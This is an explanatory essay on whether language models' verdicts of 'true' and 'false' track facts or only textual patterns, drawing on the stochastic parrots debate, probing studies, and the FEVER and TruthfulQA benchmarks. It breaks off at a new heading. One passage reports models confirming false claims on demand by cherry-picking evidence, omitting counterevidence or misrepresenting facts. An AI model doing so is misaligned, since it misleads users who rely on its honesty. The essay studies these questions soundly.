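# Does a language model that says "false" track truth, or only the way people write about falsehoods?

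## Language models and the words "true" and "false"

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting which word is likely to come next, given the words so far. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and people often ask them whether a claim is true. Suppose a user asks whether the sentence "The Eiffel Tower was moved to Rome in 1994" is true or false, and the model writes "False".

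The answer is right, but it is less clear which of two explanations accounts for it. According to the commentary explanation, the model gives the verdict that usually accompanies similar passages in text. Sentences that put a famous monument in the wrong city occur mostly in quizzes, lists of hoaxes and fact-checking columns, where the word "false" tends to come soon after. The model continues this pattern, and the tower's actual location plays no role. (This is the charge that a language model is a "stochastic parrot", applied to truth-talk, the use of "true", "false" and similar words about statements.) According to the truth-tracking explanation, the verdict depends on whether the statement is true. If the facts had been different in a way the model could have known about, it would have given a different verdict.

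The example is consistent with both explanations. If engineers really had moved the tower to Rome, newspapers and guidebooks would have reported it, and a model that learned from them would have written "True". The commentary explanation predicts this too, because the comments people write would have changed along with the tower's location. The predictions differ only when people's comments don't reflect the facts, such as for a false statement that most people call true or one so obscure that nobody has ever commented on it.

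### Predicting the next word

The university textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates next-word prediction with the phrase "So long and thanks for". In this example, the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" a probability of 0.33, and less likely words share the rest. To produce text, the program draws one word at random in proportion to these probabilities, adds it to the context, and computes new probabilities for the next word. The units are actually tokens, which are words or parts of words.

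For the Eiffel Tower the numbers might look as follows. They are invented.

| Next word | After the passage alone | After the passage and "True or false?" |
|---|---|---|
| False | 0.001 | 0.86 |
| True | 0.001 | 0.07 |
| The | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| It | 0.18 | 0.01 |
| any other word | 0.608 | 0.04 |

Given only the passage, the model will most likely continue the story, as text usually does. Adding the question moves nearly all the probability onto "true" and "false", and the verdict is normally the more probable of the two. In *Large Language Models*, a chapter of the same textbook, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) describe using this procedure to judge the tone of a sentence. They give the model the prompt "The sentiment of the sentence 'I like Jackie Chan' is:" and compare the probabilities of "positive" and "negative".

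The comparison with tone is limited. The words "I like Jackie Chan" are enough to show that the sentence is friendly, but a reader has to know where the Eiffel Tower is to tell that "The Eiffel Tower was moved to Rome in 1994" is false. The 0.86 probability on "False" must therefore depend on information from outside the sentence, which a model without a search tool can only get from its training.

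Training has two stages. In the first, pretraining, developers run text through the model, often trillions of words, and adjust its weights (the numbers that fix how it turns input into output) so that it gives more probability to the word that actually came next. As Jurafsky and Martin point out, a model can learn in this way that the square root of 4 is 2 and that Virginia Woolf wrote *A Room of One's Own*. It can also learn to associate professors only with male pronouns, if the text keeps putting "he" after "The professor said that". In each case, the procedure rewards the model for matching the text, even where the text is wrong.

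Pretraining yields a program that continues text plausibly but does not reliably answer questions. In post-training, developers turn it into a chatbot by training it on examples of requests with good responses, and then on people's rankings of its own responses, which favour helpful, honest and harmless ones. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) warn against the "redescription fallacy" of inferring that a model only predicts tokens because pretraining minimises errors in next-token prediction. The inference overlooks post-training, and it also confuses the objective that shaped a system with everything the system learned to do. They are right, so the pretraining objective alone does not establish the commentary explanation. But their point does not support the truth-tracking explanation, because a system that could have learned to track truth may not have done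 so.

To get from the passage to the word "False", the model turns each token into a long list of numbers and revises these lists over many layers, drawing on the surrounding tokens. The last layer yields the probabilities for the next token. The numbers the model computes along the way are its activations. They change with every text, while the model's weights stay fixed during use. If anything inside the model distinguishes true statements from false ones as it processes them, it should be in the activations.

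### Asserting, passing a verdict, using a claim

A model can do at least three things with the claim that the Eiffel Tower was moved to Rome in 1994. It can assert the claim as its own answer to a question, call it true or false, or use the claim or its denial in reasoning. For example, if a tourist staying near the Colosseum asks how to get to the Eiffel Tower and the model suggests a flight to Paris, it has used the denial, although neither the claim nor the word "false" came up.

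In people, calling a sentence false and not relying on it mostly go together, but nothing guarantees that they do in a model. A model that writes "False" when asked could, a page later, include the tower in a walking tour of Rome because the passage that places it there is still in its context. Another model might plan every trip correctly but call the sentence true once a user insists that it is.

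A speaker can produce a sentence without asserting it. *Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) studies this distinction using a puzzle from the philosopher G. E. Moore. The sentence "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" may well be true, yet nobody can sensibly assert it, because to assert something is to present oneself as believing it or having grounds for it. But a pupil can read "It is raining" off a worksheet and add that she doesn't believe it without saying anything absurd. Zheng and colleagues built 200 sentences on Moore's pattern and asked twelve models whether what the speaker said made sense. The models accepted the sentences more often when the speaker was reading aloud instead of asserting. The average increase was 53 percentage points when the models reasoned in writing first and 40 when they did not. For ordinary coherent sentences, the same change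 of setting made a difference of only 6 and 15 points, respectively.

So the models' judgements do respond to the difference between asserting a sentence and merely voicing it. It is less clear how the models reach those judgements. Zheng and colleagues also asked them what they would say in various states of evidence and belief, and then what state a speaker must be in to say such a thing. If the models were working out the speaker's state of mind from how they would speak themselves, the two sets of answers should have matched, but they did not. The name "Moore" also appeared more than 89% of the time in the written reasoning of some models, including Claude Haiku 5.5. That looks like a rule recalled from texts about the paradox, as the commentary explanation would predict. This evidence is suggestive at best, because what a model writes before its answer may not be what produced the answer.

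Philosophers dispute whether a model can assert anything in Moore's sense. The Eiffel Tower example requires only a weaker sense, in which a model asserts a claim when it gives the claim as its own answer rather than quoting it or writing it into a story.

Even in this thin sense, a model's assertions can diverge from its verdicts. Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, put about 13,000 claims on health, science and general knowledge to several models, wording the request for each claim in five ways. The mildest was a neutral request to verify the claim, and the strongest was a demand for a report confirming it, for instance that the Great Sphinx of Giza lies east of the Nile (it lies to the west). Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with its reasoning mode on, rejected 84.0% of the false claims when asked to verify them and 58.8%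 when told to write the report. For GPT-OSS 20B, a much smaller model from OpenAI, the figures were 78.8% and 29.6%. Because the claims were the same throughout, Gemini must have rejected at least a quarter of the false ones when asked to verify them but not when told to write the report. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may well reject more false claims when told to confirm them.

What the drop means depends on how one interprets such a report. A copywriter can write up a claim she thinks is false, and her text is then closer to the pupil's reading aloud than to an assertion. Some of the evidence fits that picture. Sathyanathan and colleagues examined 240 responses in which two of the models had supported false claims, and in 43% of them the model selected favourable evidence, left out contrary evidence or misrepresented the facts. But in more than half of the responses, the written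 reasoning expressed uncertainty. In those, the model usually made a small error while assembling its support, then built later steps on it. By the end of such a response, the model was using the false material as a premise and no longer just complying.

### Disquotation

What ties a verdict to assertion and use is a rule about the word "true". From "'Snow is white' is true" one may step to "Snow is white", and from "Snow is white" one may step back. Philosophers call the step disquotation, since it removes the quotation marks. The general pattern, which the logician Alfred Tarski made famous, is

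"p" is true if and only if p,

where any declarative sentence can take the place of p. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deflationism About Truth* (1997), an entry last revised in 2026, quotes W. V. Quine's gloss on it: "By calling the sentence true, we call snow white." With "false" the step brings in a "not". Frank Ramsey held that "It is false that Caesar was murdered" means no more than that Caesar was not murdered.

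Calling the Eiffel Tower passage false is therefore a claim about the tower as well as the passage. If "False" has its ordinary meaning, a model that writes it is committed to the claim that the tower did not move to Rome in 1994. It should not go on to say that the tower did move, or send tourists to Rome to see it. A person who agreed that the passage was false but still booked a trip to Rome to see the tower would have made a mistake or failed to understand what "false" is for.

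"True" is also harder to teach by pointing than a word like "cat". A parent can point at a cat, but "true" applies to statements, and the ink of a true sentence looks just like the ink of a false one. True statements have no obvious feature in common. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares "Caracas is the capital of Venezuela" with "The earth revolves around the sun". The political history of Venezuela explains why the first is true, the physics of the solar system explains why the second is, and the two explanations are unrelated. Deflationists, who hold that disquotation is all or nearly all there is to the meaning of "true", conclude that true statements share no deeper nature. Their opponents reply that both statements correspond to the facts, but a parent can't point at correspondence either.

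A language model's training data contain sentences labeled "true" and "false", so they include the very things those words apply to, whereas they don't include any of the animals that the word "cat" applies to. But to label a new sentence about the tower correctly, the model needs to have learned something about the tower, and knowing how the word "true" works doesn't help with that.

Calling a sentence true amounts to asserting it (disquotation), but on the usual account the word "true" is still useful because speakers do not always have the sentence to hand. Someone who says "Everything the guide told us is false" rejects all the guide's remarks without repeating any of them, and a listener who later learns that the guide put the Eiffel Tower in Rome can conclude that it isn't there. Such uses are hard to account for with the simplest form of the commentary explanation, because there is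 no passage in view for the word to accompany. A defender can reply that people also write down inferences of this kind, and that a model could have learned those patterns too.

### What is in dispute

People who argue over a model's "False" are often asking different questions. Some ask whether the word means anything when a model produces it, and whether "Eiffel Tower" in the model's output refers to the tower. Others ask whether the model has the concept of truth, or whether training has directed it toward getting things right or only toward producing text that people find plausible. Still others ask what in the activations leads to the word "False", and whether it correlates with the statement being false or with something that tends to accompany falsity.

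In their survey, Millière and Buckner treat meaning, representation, belief and reasoning as separate debates, and they observe that people's background assumptions, often unstated, determine which evidence they count as relevant. Meaning, having a concept of truth and aiming at truth also need to be considered separately. The word "False" printed on the back of a quiz card means false, though the card has no concepts. A practised liar has the concept of truth but does not aim to tell the truth. An internal signal that separated true statements from false ones would not settle whether a model aims at truth, since the model could use the same signal to write convincing lines for a dishonest character in a novel.

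## The stochastic parrots objection applied to talk of truth

The commentary explanation applies a wider objection to one pair of words. The wider objection is that a program that learns only from text never learns what the text means. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, made the case for it a year before the phrase "stochastic parrot" appeared. (NLU stands for natural language understanding.)

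Bender and Koller use "form" to mean any observable piece of language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file, and "meaning" to mean a relation between form and something outside language. A speaker who says "Open the window!" has an intention about a window, and a listener understands her by working out that intention from the words and the situation. The words also have a conventional meaning, which stays the same from one use to the next. Bender and Koller don't choose among theories of conventional meaning, but they assume that any such meaning can be interpreted, for example by checking whether a sentence is true of a given picture of the world.

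So truth is part of meaning. Knowing what "The Eiffel Tower was moved to Rome in 1994" means requires some way of comparing the sentence with the world. If a program that has learned only form has no way to make that comparison, its "False" is also only form.

### The octopus on the cable

Bender and Koller argue from a thought experiment. Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and chat by telegraph over an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. He knows no English and can't observe the islands, but he is very good at finding statistical patterns. Over time he learns to predict B's replies, and he notices that some words turn up in similar contexts. One day he cuts the cable and starts answering A as if he were B.

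O manages small talk, because his replies only have to be coherent. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends B detailed instructions for building one and asks how it went. O doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, but he knows that B often replied "Cool idea, great job!" when A sent similar messages about nails, so he sends that. A may well be satisfied, but only because she supplies the meaning herself. Later, a bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and begs B for a way to turn them into a weapon. O has nothing useful to send, which would expose him if the bear didn't eat A first.

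The story can be extended to include verdicts of true and false. Suppose A and B also play a quiz in which A sends a sentence and B replies "true" or "false". O notices that B replies "false" to messages about sea serpents and "true" to messages that pair France with Paris, and after a few years he can play B's part well. Then A writes, "The palm tree by your hut fell down last night. True or false?" O can only send the word B usually sent after similar messages, and he would be right only by luck.

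O's failure to answer the question about the palm tree doesn't show that he doesn't understand "false". A fluent English speaker on a third island, listening to the same cable, knows what "false" means and couldn't answer it either, but only because she can't see the tree. According to Bender and Koller, O also has no idea what a palm tree is or what it would be for one to fall. The quiz can't reveal this difference if O and the English speaker send the same answers.

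### A prediction about sums

Bender and Koller also tested the bear scenario on a real program, OpenAI's GPT-2, which had only been pretrained. One of its suggestions was to "take one stick and punch the bear, and then run faster to the store". They then gave it "Three plus five equals" and collected five continuations. Four gave a number (seven, six, ten and five), and the other turned into dialogue. Bender and Koller concluded that the problem was beyond GPT-2 and, they would argue, beyond "any pure LM", meaning any model trained only to predict text.

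The claim about GPT-2 was fair, but the claim about every pure language model was wrong. In May 2020, weeks before the conference where the paper appeared, OpenAI described GPT-3, a much larger model that also had only pretraining. Given a few worked examples in the prompt, GPT-3 got essentially all of OpenAI's two-digit addition problems right.

This matters for the theory because Bender and Koller thought that completing the sum required interpreting language into an external world, here that of arithmetic. Either a model trained only on form had learned some of that interpretation, or the sum never required it. They faced the same choice over machine translation. They granted that a program trained without any paired translations would seem to contradict their thesis if it matched the accuracy of ordinary systems, and they suggested that accurate translation might then turn out not to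 require understanding. That reply is consistent, but if a task stops requiring understanding as soon as a model masters it, the thesis no longer predicts anything about what models can do.

GPT-3's sums don't prove the opposite thesis either. "Three plus five equals eight" must occur many times in the training text, and a model could repeat it the way O repeats "great job". Sums that nobody has written down are better evidence, because the model has no earlier answer to copy.

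### The parrot and the question

Bender, Gebru and colleagues took up the argument in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021) and gave it the name it is now known by. Much of their paper concerns other problems with very large models, such as carbon emissions and prejudice in the training text. They define a language model as a system trained to predict strings of text. They write that it works by "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, using probabilities of how the forms combine but "without any reference to meaning". They call such a system a stochastic parrot ("stochastic" means governed by chance). They also warn that people impute meaning where there is none. On this view, a user who takes "False" as a considered judgement about the Eiffel Tower would be making the mistake A made about the octopus.

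In *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist at Imperial College London, considers what users are really asking a model. Suppose a user types "The first person to walk on the Moon was" and the model replies "Neil Armstrong". In his view, the user has really asked which words are most likely to come next, given how words are distributed in a vast body of public text, rather than who first walked on the Moon. "Neil Armstrong" is a good answer to the question about words. By the same reasoning, a user who types "The Eiffel Tower was moved to Rome in 1994. True or false?" would be asking which of the two words is more likely to come next.

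This is close to the commentary explanation, but Shanahan describes only what the user asks and leaves open how the model finds the answer. His description would still hold if the model's best way of predicting the next word were to work out where the tower is.

### Several objections under one name

People now use "stochastic parrot" for a number of claims that don't stand or fall together. Applied to the verdict on the Eiffel Tower, they look like this:

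| Claim about the model | What it implies about "False" | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| It only recombines word sequences it has met | Similar strings came before "false" in the training text | Correct verdicts on sentences unlike any in that text |
| Its competence is shallow | The verdict may flip if someone rewords the passage | Verdicts that stay correct under rewording |
| It can't revise its views | No news about the tower could change the verdict for good | Lasting revision in response to evidence |
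| Its words have no link to things | "Eiffel Tower" in its output doesn't refer to the tower | Depends on what reference requires |
| It has no goals | The verdict is not an attempt to get anything right | Depends on what counts as a goal |
| It can't answer for what it says | Nobody can hold the model to its "False" | No test score; perhaps a change in how people treat models |

The claim about recombining sequences is the easiest to refute, and it is probably not what Bender and colleagues meant in their 2021 paper. They distinguish modern models from older ones that counted short runs of words, and note that the newer models kept improving with more data where others had stalled. The claim about revision is harder to judge. If a user pastes in a news report that engineers have moved the tower, a chatbot can change its verdict for the rest of the conversation. A critic can reply that this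 is not real revision, because the model's weights stay the same and the next user gets the old answer.

The claim about answerability could be correct even if every verdict a model gave were right. A person who says "false" can lose her reputation over it, and a model probably can't. This is a serious point about assertion, but it doesn't affect whether the model's verdict depends on where the tower is. Someone who loses the argument about word sequences can easily switch to answerability without noticing that they have changed the subject.

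### The argument in steps

The argument about talk of truth combines the claims that a model's competence is shallow and that its words have no link to things. The version below is a reconstruction that applies the ideas of Bender, Koller, Shanahan and their colleagues to the word "false".

1. In training, a language model learns which text follows which.
2. "True" and "false" accompany passages in patterns that a learner can pick up without finding out whether the passages are true.
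3. Those patterns explain why the model writes "False".
4. Understanding "false" requires relating a passage to what it is about.

Therefore, the model's "False" is no evidence that it understands the word.

The conclusion is only that a model's verdict of "false" gives no reason to think the model understands the word. The model may still understand it.

The argument has much in its favor. It assumes only the kind of learning that a model's developers set out to produce, and the patterns are plentiful in quizzes, lists of hoaxes and fact-checking columns. Bender and Koller also describe a precedent, a study of BERT, a 2018 language model that had scored surprisingly well on a test of reasoning about arguments. Researchers added examples that negated one part of each original, so that words that had hinted at the right answer now occurred equally often with right and wrong answers, and BERT's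 score fell to chance. BERT had been relying on those words, which the original test could not have shown.

### The objective and the mechanism

Premise 1 describes what pretraining rewards. It supports premise 3 only if a model that learns which text follows which learns nothing else, and that assumption is the redescription fallacy that Millière and Buckner warn against. Pretraining favours any mechanism that predicts text well, and keeping track of the subject matter may be one.

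In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (journal version 2026), Goldstein and Levinstein reply to the parrot objection and to two other sceptical arguments: that models lack sensory contact with the world, and that memorisation and shortcuts explain everything they do. They conclude that all three fail. They argue more broadly that models meet leading theories' conditions for representing the world, such as having internal states that carry information about something and help to produce behaviour.

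Their main illustration is Othello-GPT, a model that researchers trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Nobody gave it the rules or showed it a board, yet it mostly produced legal moves. The researchers then trained probes, simple classifiers that read a property from a model's activations, to classify each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty. The probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time.

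A successful probe does not prove that the model uses the information. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024, preprint) explain that the activations might only preserve the list of moves, and the probe might have learned to reconstruct the board from it. To test this, researchers edit the activations so that the probe's output for a square changes colour, then check whether the model's next move changes to fit the edited board. Goldstein and Levinstein hold that the evidence from such edits favours the view that the model does use the information.

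Othello-GPT shows that learning which move follows which doesn't rule out learning about the board. It is a weaker guide to what a language model tracks when it says "false". The position on the board fixes which moves are legal, and the training games contained only legal moves, so a model that tracked the board would always predict better. Text on the internet also contains errors, lies and fiction, so a model that tracked only the facts would often predict it badly. To predict well, the model also needs to learn who tends to write what, and its verdicts about what is true or false might depend on that.

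Goldstein and Levinstein are more cautious about whether language models have minds than about whether they have representations. They find the evidence that models have beliefs and desires suggestive but inconclusive.

### What post-training adds

Premise 1 also no longer fully describes how developers train chatbots. The journalist Kelsey Piper makes this point in a 2026 column for The Argument, *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"*. She ran GPT-2 and typed "who was the president in 1880". Instead of answering, it continued the phrase with an invented history of a president who resigned under fire. When she added a request to answer in iambic pentameter, it treated the request as part of the story. Today's chatbots answer such questions because developers also post-train them. Piper concludes that calling them next-word predictors is misinformation, even if it contains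 a kernel of truth.

A reader commented beneath the column that every such model is still a next-token predictor. The reader argued that post-training only shifts the probabilities and that almost all the information comes from pretraining. The reader is right that a chatbot still outputs probabilities over tokens. But we can't tell from this what those probabilities depend on, and that may change between pretraining and post-training. One of Piper's own arguments has a similar weakness. She points out that a chatbot can produce very unlikely text on request, which she thinks a pure predictor would not do. But the request itself makes such text likely to come next.

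Her account of post-training also helps the sceptic more than she intends. She describes current models as machines for finding the response that their creators will most approve of. If so, the sceptic can change premise 1 to "the model learns which answers win approval" and keep the rest of the argument almost unchanged. Creators usually approve when a model answers "False" to a false statement, but a model could learn which verdicts people approve of without tracking anything else.

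Goldstein and Levinstein changed their description on this point. In the preprint, they wrote that developers train models to predict text and then "to tell people what they want to hear", with no direct pressure to represent truth. In the journal version, they confine the worry to pretraining and add that post-training brings in other rewards. The newer wording is more accurate, because although people's ratings favour answers that people like, developers also reward models for passing software tests or matching an answer key, and pleasing prose doesn't help with either.

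SE Gyges draws a stronger conclusion in the undated essay *Polly Wants a Better Argument*, which holds that the parrot objection covers no major model since 2023, because developers now train models on images and sound as well as text and reward them for code that runs and proofs that pass checking. Bender and Koller did leave room for this, granting that a learner equipped to recognise software tests would have a partial link between programs and what the programs do. They also considered datasets that label pairs of sentences, for instance with the word "entailed" when one sentence follows from the other. In their view, one could say either that a system trained on such labels finds instances of the relation without understanding the text, or that the labels provide a signal that goes beyond pure form.

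"True" and "false" are labels of this kind, so even pretraining text contains more than form on one of the two readings that Bender and Koller left open.

### From "can be" to "is"

According to premise 2, a learner can pick up the patterns without finding out whether the passages are true. This is hard to deny, but it is also true of people. Hardly anyone who knows that the Eiffel Tower stayed in Paris in 1994 saw it there that year. Most rely on what others have written, including some who did see it. If learning from other people's reports ruled out understanding "false", few people would understand the word when they talk about history or distant countries.

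The sceptic needs premise 3, the claim that such patterns produce the verdict. A model may be able to learn a pattern without having learned it or relying on it. A pupil can pass a true-or-false exam by marking every statement that contains "always" as false. To find out whether she did, the teacher has to set statements in which "always" is correct and see how she marks them. Researchers ran this kind of check on BERT, and the result supported the sceptic. They would have to repeat it for a newer model or a different kind of statement.

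### Statistics and truth in one explanation

Some sceptics treat the matter as settled because they know what kind of machine a language model is. Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, call this the "Just an X" fallacy. They collect phrases such as "just autocomplete on steroids" from journalists and researchers, and object that the sceptics' conclusion depends entirely on the word "just". Michael Jordan is a basketball player, but it doesn't follow that he is just a basketball player. Likewise, a hundred-dollar bill is dyed cotton and linen, but it is also worth a hundred dollars.

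Cappelen and Dever then consider a more careful version of the objection, which comes close to the step from premise 1 to premise 3. It adds the claim that a model's statistical features fully explain everything the model does. They reply first that nobody knows how to establish such a claim, for language models or for brains. They also argue that the claim fails to help the sceptic on either reading. If "everything the model does" includes understanding and answering questions, the sceptic has conceded that the model does these things. If it excludes them, the sceptic has assumed what was in dispute.

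The dilemma is less damaging than it looks, because a sceptic can describe what needs explaining in terms both sides accept, for instance that the model writes "False" after these passages and "True" after those. If a mechanism that follows wording and familiar commentary predicted all of this, including the answers on new cases, we wouldn't need to suppose anything more. This argument doesn't beg the question, but as Cappelen and Dever say in their first reply, somebody would have to show that the mechanism does predict all of it.

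Much of the confusion comes from the word "statistical", which covers two different kinds of explanation. In the broader sense, every verdict a model gives has a statistical explanation, because the model computes probabilities with weights learned from text. That is compatible with tracking the truth. A pocket calculator adding three and five shows 8 because of voltages in its circuits, and also because three plus five is eight, since its designers arranged the circuits so that the display would follow the sum. In the narrower sense, a verdict has a statistical explanation if it follows features such as the style of the passage or how often people have called similar passages false. This explanation does compete with the truth-tracking one, because the two predict different verdicts when those features don't match the facts. Premise 3 needs the narrower sense, but general knowledge of how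 language models work supports only the broader one.

### How much one verdict shows

Suppose premise 3 is simply unknown. The conclusion can still hold for particular verdicts, and a little probability shows why. A verdict is evidence for the truth-tracking explanation over the commentary explanation to the extent that this ratio is greater than 1:

P(verdict, if the model tracks truth) ÷ P(verdict, if the model follows commentary).

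For the Eiffel Tower, both explanations make "False" very likely. If its probability is 0.95 under each, the ratio is 1, and the verdict is not evidence for one over the other. So the sceptic is right about this example, even without premise 3, because following commentary would have produced the same word.

The ratio changes with the statement. Most writers may repeat a false claim as true while a few reliable sources in the training text correct it. For such a claim, a model that follows the usual commentary might write "False" with a probability of 0.2, and one that tracks truth might do so with a probability of 0.8. With these invented numbers, the ratio is 4, and the evidence from a series of such verdicts would accumulate quickly. The four premises don't show that a model would fail on statements like these, and a sceptic who expects it to fail is making a prediction that researchers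 can test.

Even a long run of such successes would support truth-tracking without proving it. Whether a model that tracks truth also understands "false" depends on premise 4 and on what kind of relation to the tower it requires. Bender and Koller build a strict requirement into their definition of meaning, which Gyges calls circular. Other theories of meaning require less.

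## What a verdict of "false" could be following instead of falsehood

If a model's "False" doesn't depend on where the Eiffel Tower is, it must depend on something else about the passage. The passage is hard to believe, contradicts what nearly everyone says, and reads like an item from a list of hoaxes. A model that responded to any one of these features would give the right answer here. To find out which feature matters, researchers need true passages that have the feature or false passages that lack it.

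### Properties that often accompany falsehood

Telltale wording means words or phrases that occur more often in false passages than in true ones, such as "hoax" or "miracle cure". A claim has low plausibility if it fits badly with how things usually go. It conflicts with common opinion if most people who have written about it reject it. A passage may also come from an unreliable source, or have the register (characteristic style) of one, like the capital letters and exclamation marks of a chain email.

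| Property | True, but has the property | False, but lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Telltale wording | "Piltdown Man was a hoax" | "The Eiffel Tower is in Lyon" |
| Low plausibility | "Venus takes longer to spin once than to orbit the Sun" | "Tim Roth is an American actor" (he is English) |
| Conflict with common opinion | An unpopular truth, at a time when most writers deny it | A popular error, such as that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis |
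| Unreliable source or register | A correct football score in a gossip magazine | A well-written fabrication in the style of an encyclopedia |

Plausibility and common opinion are easy to confuse. The sentence about Venus sounds wrong to someone who has never thought about it, but astronomers and encyclopedia writers all agree that it is true. A model would therefore misjudge the sentence if it relied on plausibility, but not if it followed what people have written about Venus.

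Common opinion is the hardest of the four to separate from truth, because any test needs an answer key, and the people who write the key rely on published sources that the model may also have learned from. A statement's source is a useful cue because false statements tend to cluster in the same documents.

### A rule about the word "hoax"

Suppose 400 of 1,000 passages are false, and all 400 use the word "hoax", as in "The Moon landings were a hoax". Another 500 are true and don't use the word. The last 100 correctly report real hoaxes, such as Piltdown Man, a supposed fossil ancestor that someone had assembled from a human skull and an ape's jaw. A program that says "false" whenever a passage contains "hoax", and "true" otherwise, is right on 900 passages and wrong on the 100 true reports of hoaxes.

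A second program looks up the facts but makes mistakes, and it gets 10% of each group wrong.

| Passages | Number | "Hoax" rule correct | Fact-based program correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| False, with "hoax" | 400 | 400 | 360 |
| True, without "hoax" | 500 | 500 | 450 |
| True, with "hoax" | 100 | 0 | 90 |
| All | 1,000 | 900 | 900 |

Both programs score 90%. Overall accuracy hides the difference because it is an average over the groups, weighted by the number of passages in each. If only 10 of the 1,000 passages were true reports of hoaxes, the rule would score 99% without being any better at telling truth from falsehood.

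The collection also contains no false passages without the word "hoax". A test that can distinguish the rule from the fact-based program needs equal numbers of true and false passages with and without the word, say 100 of each of the four kinds. The rule then gets 200 of 400 right, no better than chance, while the fact-based program gets 360.

Such a test catches only the cues its designers thought of. If they balanced the passages for "hoax", they could still miss that the model relies on "secretly" to judge a statement false. Probes have the same problem, because a cue can also separate true from false statements in a model's activations.

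### Verdicts from the claim alone

Researchers found a real version of the "hoax" rule in FEVER, a dataset for training programs to check claims against Wikipedia. Each claim comes with evidence, and the program has to decide whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or isn't enough to tell. *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models* (Schuster, Shah and colleagues, 2019) trained the language model BERT to choose among these three answers from the claim alone. It was right 61.7% of the time, against 33.3% for always choosing the same answer. The leading system, which read the evidence, was only about 8 percentage points better.

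Much of the explanation was that people had written the false claims by altering true ones, often by adding a negation. In the training set, 83% of the occurrences of "did not" and 88% of those of "failed to" were in refuted claims. These phrases are a poor guide to falsehood in general. As Schuster and colleagues point out, the claim that the tennis player Simona Halep "failed to ever win a Wimbledon title" was correct until July 2019, when her win made the same wording false.

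BERT might also have recognised some false claims using facts it had learned from Wikipedia in pretraining. To check how much such knowledge mattered, Schuster and colleagues trained a simpler classifier twice, once with word representations learned from a large body of text and once with random ones. It scored 57.3% with the learned representations and 54.1% with the random ones, so knowledge from other text added little for that classifier, although it could have added more for BERT.

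They then built a balanced test. For example, the claim "Aristotle spent time in Athens" came with evidence that he joined Plato's Academy there. They wrote the opposite claim, "Aristotle did not visit Athens", and invented evidence that he never went. Swapping the evidence between the two claims gave two more pairs, in which the evidence refutes the claim. Each claim appeared once with each label, so a program using only the claim would score 50%. Three systems that had scored between 81% and 86% on ordinary FEVER pairs scored between 56% and 59% on the new ones.

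The drop shows that the systems made little use of the evidence, but by itself it doesn't show that they relied on phrases such as "did not". A program that had stored the fact that Aristotle lived in Athens, and made no use of the invented evidence, would also score 50%. It would fail FEVER's task, but its verdicts would track the truth about Aristotle. The case that the systems relied on telltale wording therefore also depends on the phrase counts and the comparison with random representations.

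The problem was hard to fix by retraining. Schuster and colleagues gave more weight to examples in which a giveaway phrase came with an unexpected label, which raised BERT's accuracy on the balanced test from 58.3% to 61.6%. *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) compares several later methods, the best of which reached about 66%. Other researchers changed the data instead. *A Review on Fact Extraction and Verification* (2020) describes VitaminC, a dataset that pairs each claim with two similarly worded pieces of evidence, one that supports it and one that contradicts it.

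It is doubtful how much of this carries over to a chatbot. People wrote FEVER's claims specifically for the dataset, and *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020) reports that this made the bias worse than in datasets of naturally occurring claims. The systems also learned their verdicts from FEVER, where "did not" was an excellent cue that a claim was false. A chatbot learns from all kinds of text, including many true sentences that contain "did not".

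### Popular errors

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tests whether models repeat false things that people commonly say. It has 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a misconception, in 38 categories including health, law and conspiracy theories. Lin and colleagues call a false answer an "imitative falsehood" if it is likely given the text a model learned from. A model that is better at predicting that text should give these false answers more often.

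The best model, the largest GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthful answers, answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. The largest models were generally the least truthful. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 described what a mirror is, while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck.

This is what the commentary explanation predicts, but there were other possible causes. Lin and colleagues had discarded questions that the largest GPT-3 consistently got right, which biased the test against that model. However, they hadn't used the GPT-Neo/J family to choose questions, and its larger models also did worse. To check whether the wording was confusing the models, they turned the questions into ordinary trivia by changing one to three words, and larger models did better on these. Paraphrasing the original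 questions made little difference to the results.

The scoring also favoured models that said little. "No comment" counted as truthful because it asserts nothing false, and larger models gave more informative answers. When Lin and colleagues counted only answers that were both true and informative, the best model's score fell to 21% and the person's to 87%. But larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version, where a model couldn't gain by saying little. No model did significantly better than random guessing on that version.

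TruthfulQA measures what models assert when they answer questions, not which statements they call false. But Lin and colleagues also trained a mid-sized GPT-3 to label answers to the TruthfulQA questions as true or false. It agreed with human judges on 90% to 96% of answers from models left out of its training data. However, its training examples covered the same questions, so it could have learned the right answer to each one without learning anything that would help it judge a new misconception.

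Lee, Arockiaraj and Jin (2023), in *Linguistic Properties of Truthful Response*, trained a classifier to tell GPT-3's true answers to TruthfulQA questions from its false ones using only features of style, such as the number of adjectives. It was right 75.6% of the time. But 642 of the 836 answers were false, so labelling every answer "false" would have been right about 77% of the time. When Lee and colleagues trained the classifier on TruthfulQA and tested it on answers to elementary science questions, or the reverse, accuracy fell to about 25%. They acknowledge that the classifier often leaned towards a single label, which could account for most of both results. The experiment is therefore little evidence that style reveals falsehood, even within TruthfulQA.

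The models in the main TruthfulQA experiments date from 2021 or earlier, and most had only pretraining. Lin and colleagues expected further training to help more than size alone, and the newer models in their appendix did score better, though still well below the human score. A high score from a current model would be harder to interpret, because the questions and answers are public and later models may have learned from them. Many published articles also correct famous misconceptions, so a model that calls the claim about knuckles false may be following those articles.

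### Judging by the source

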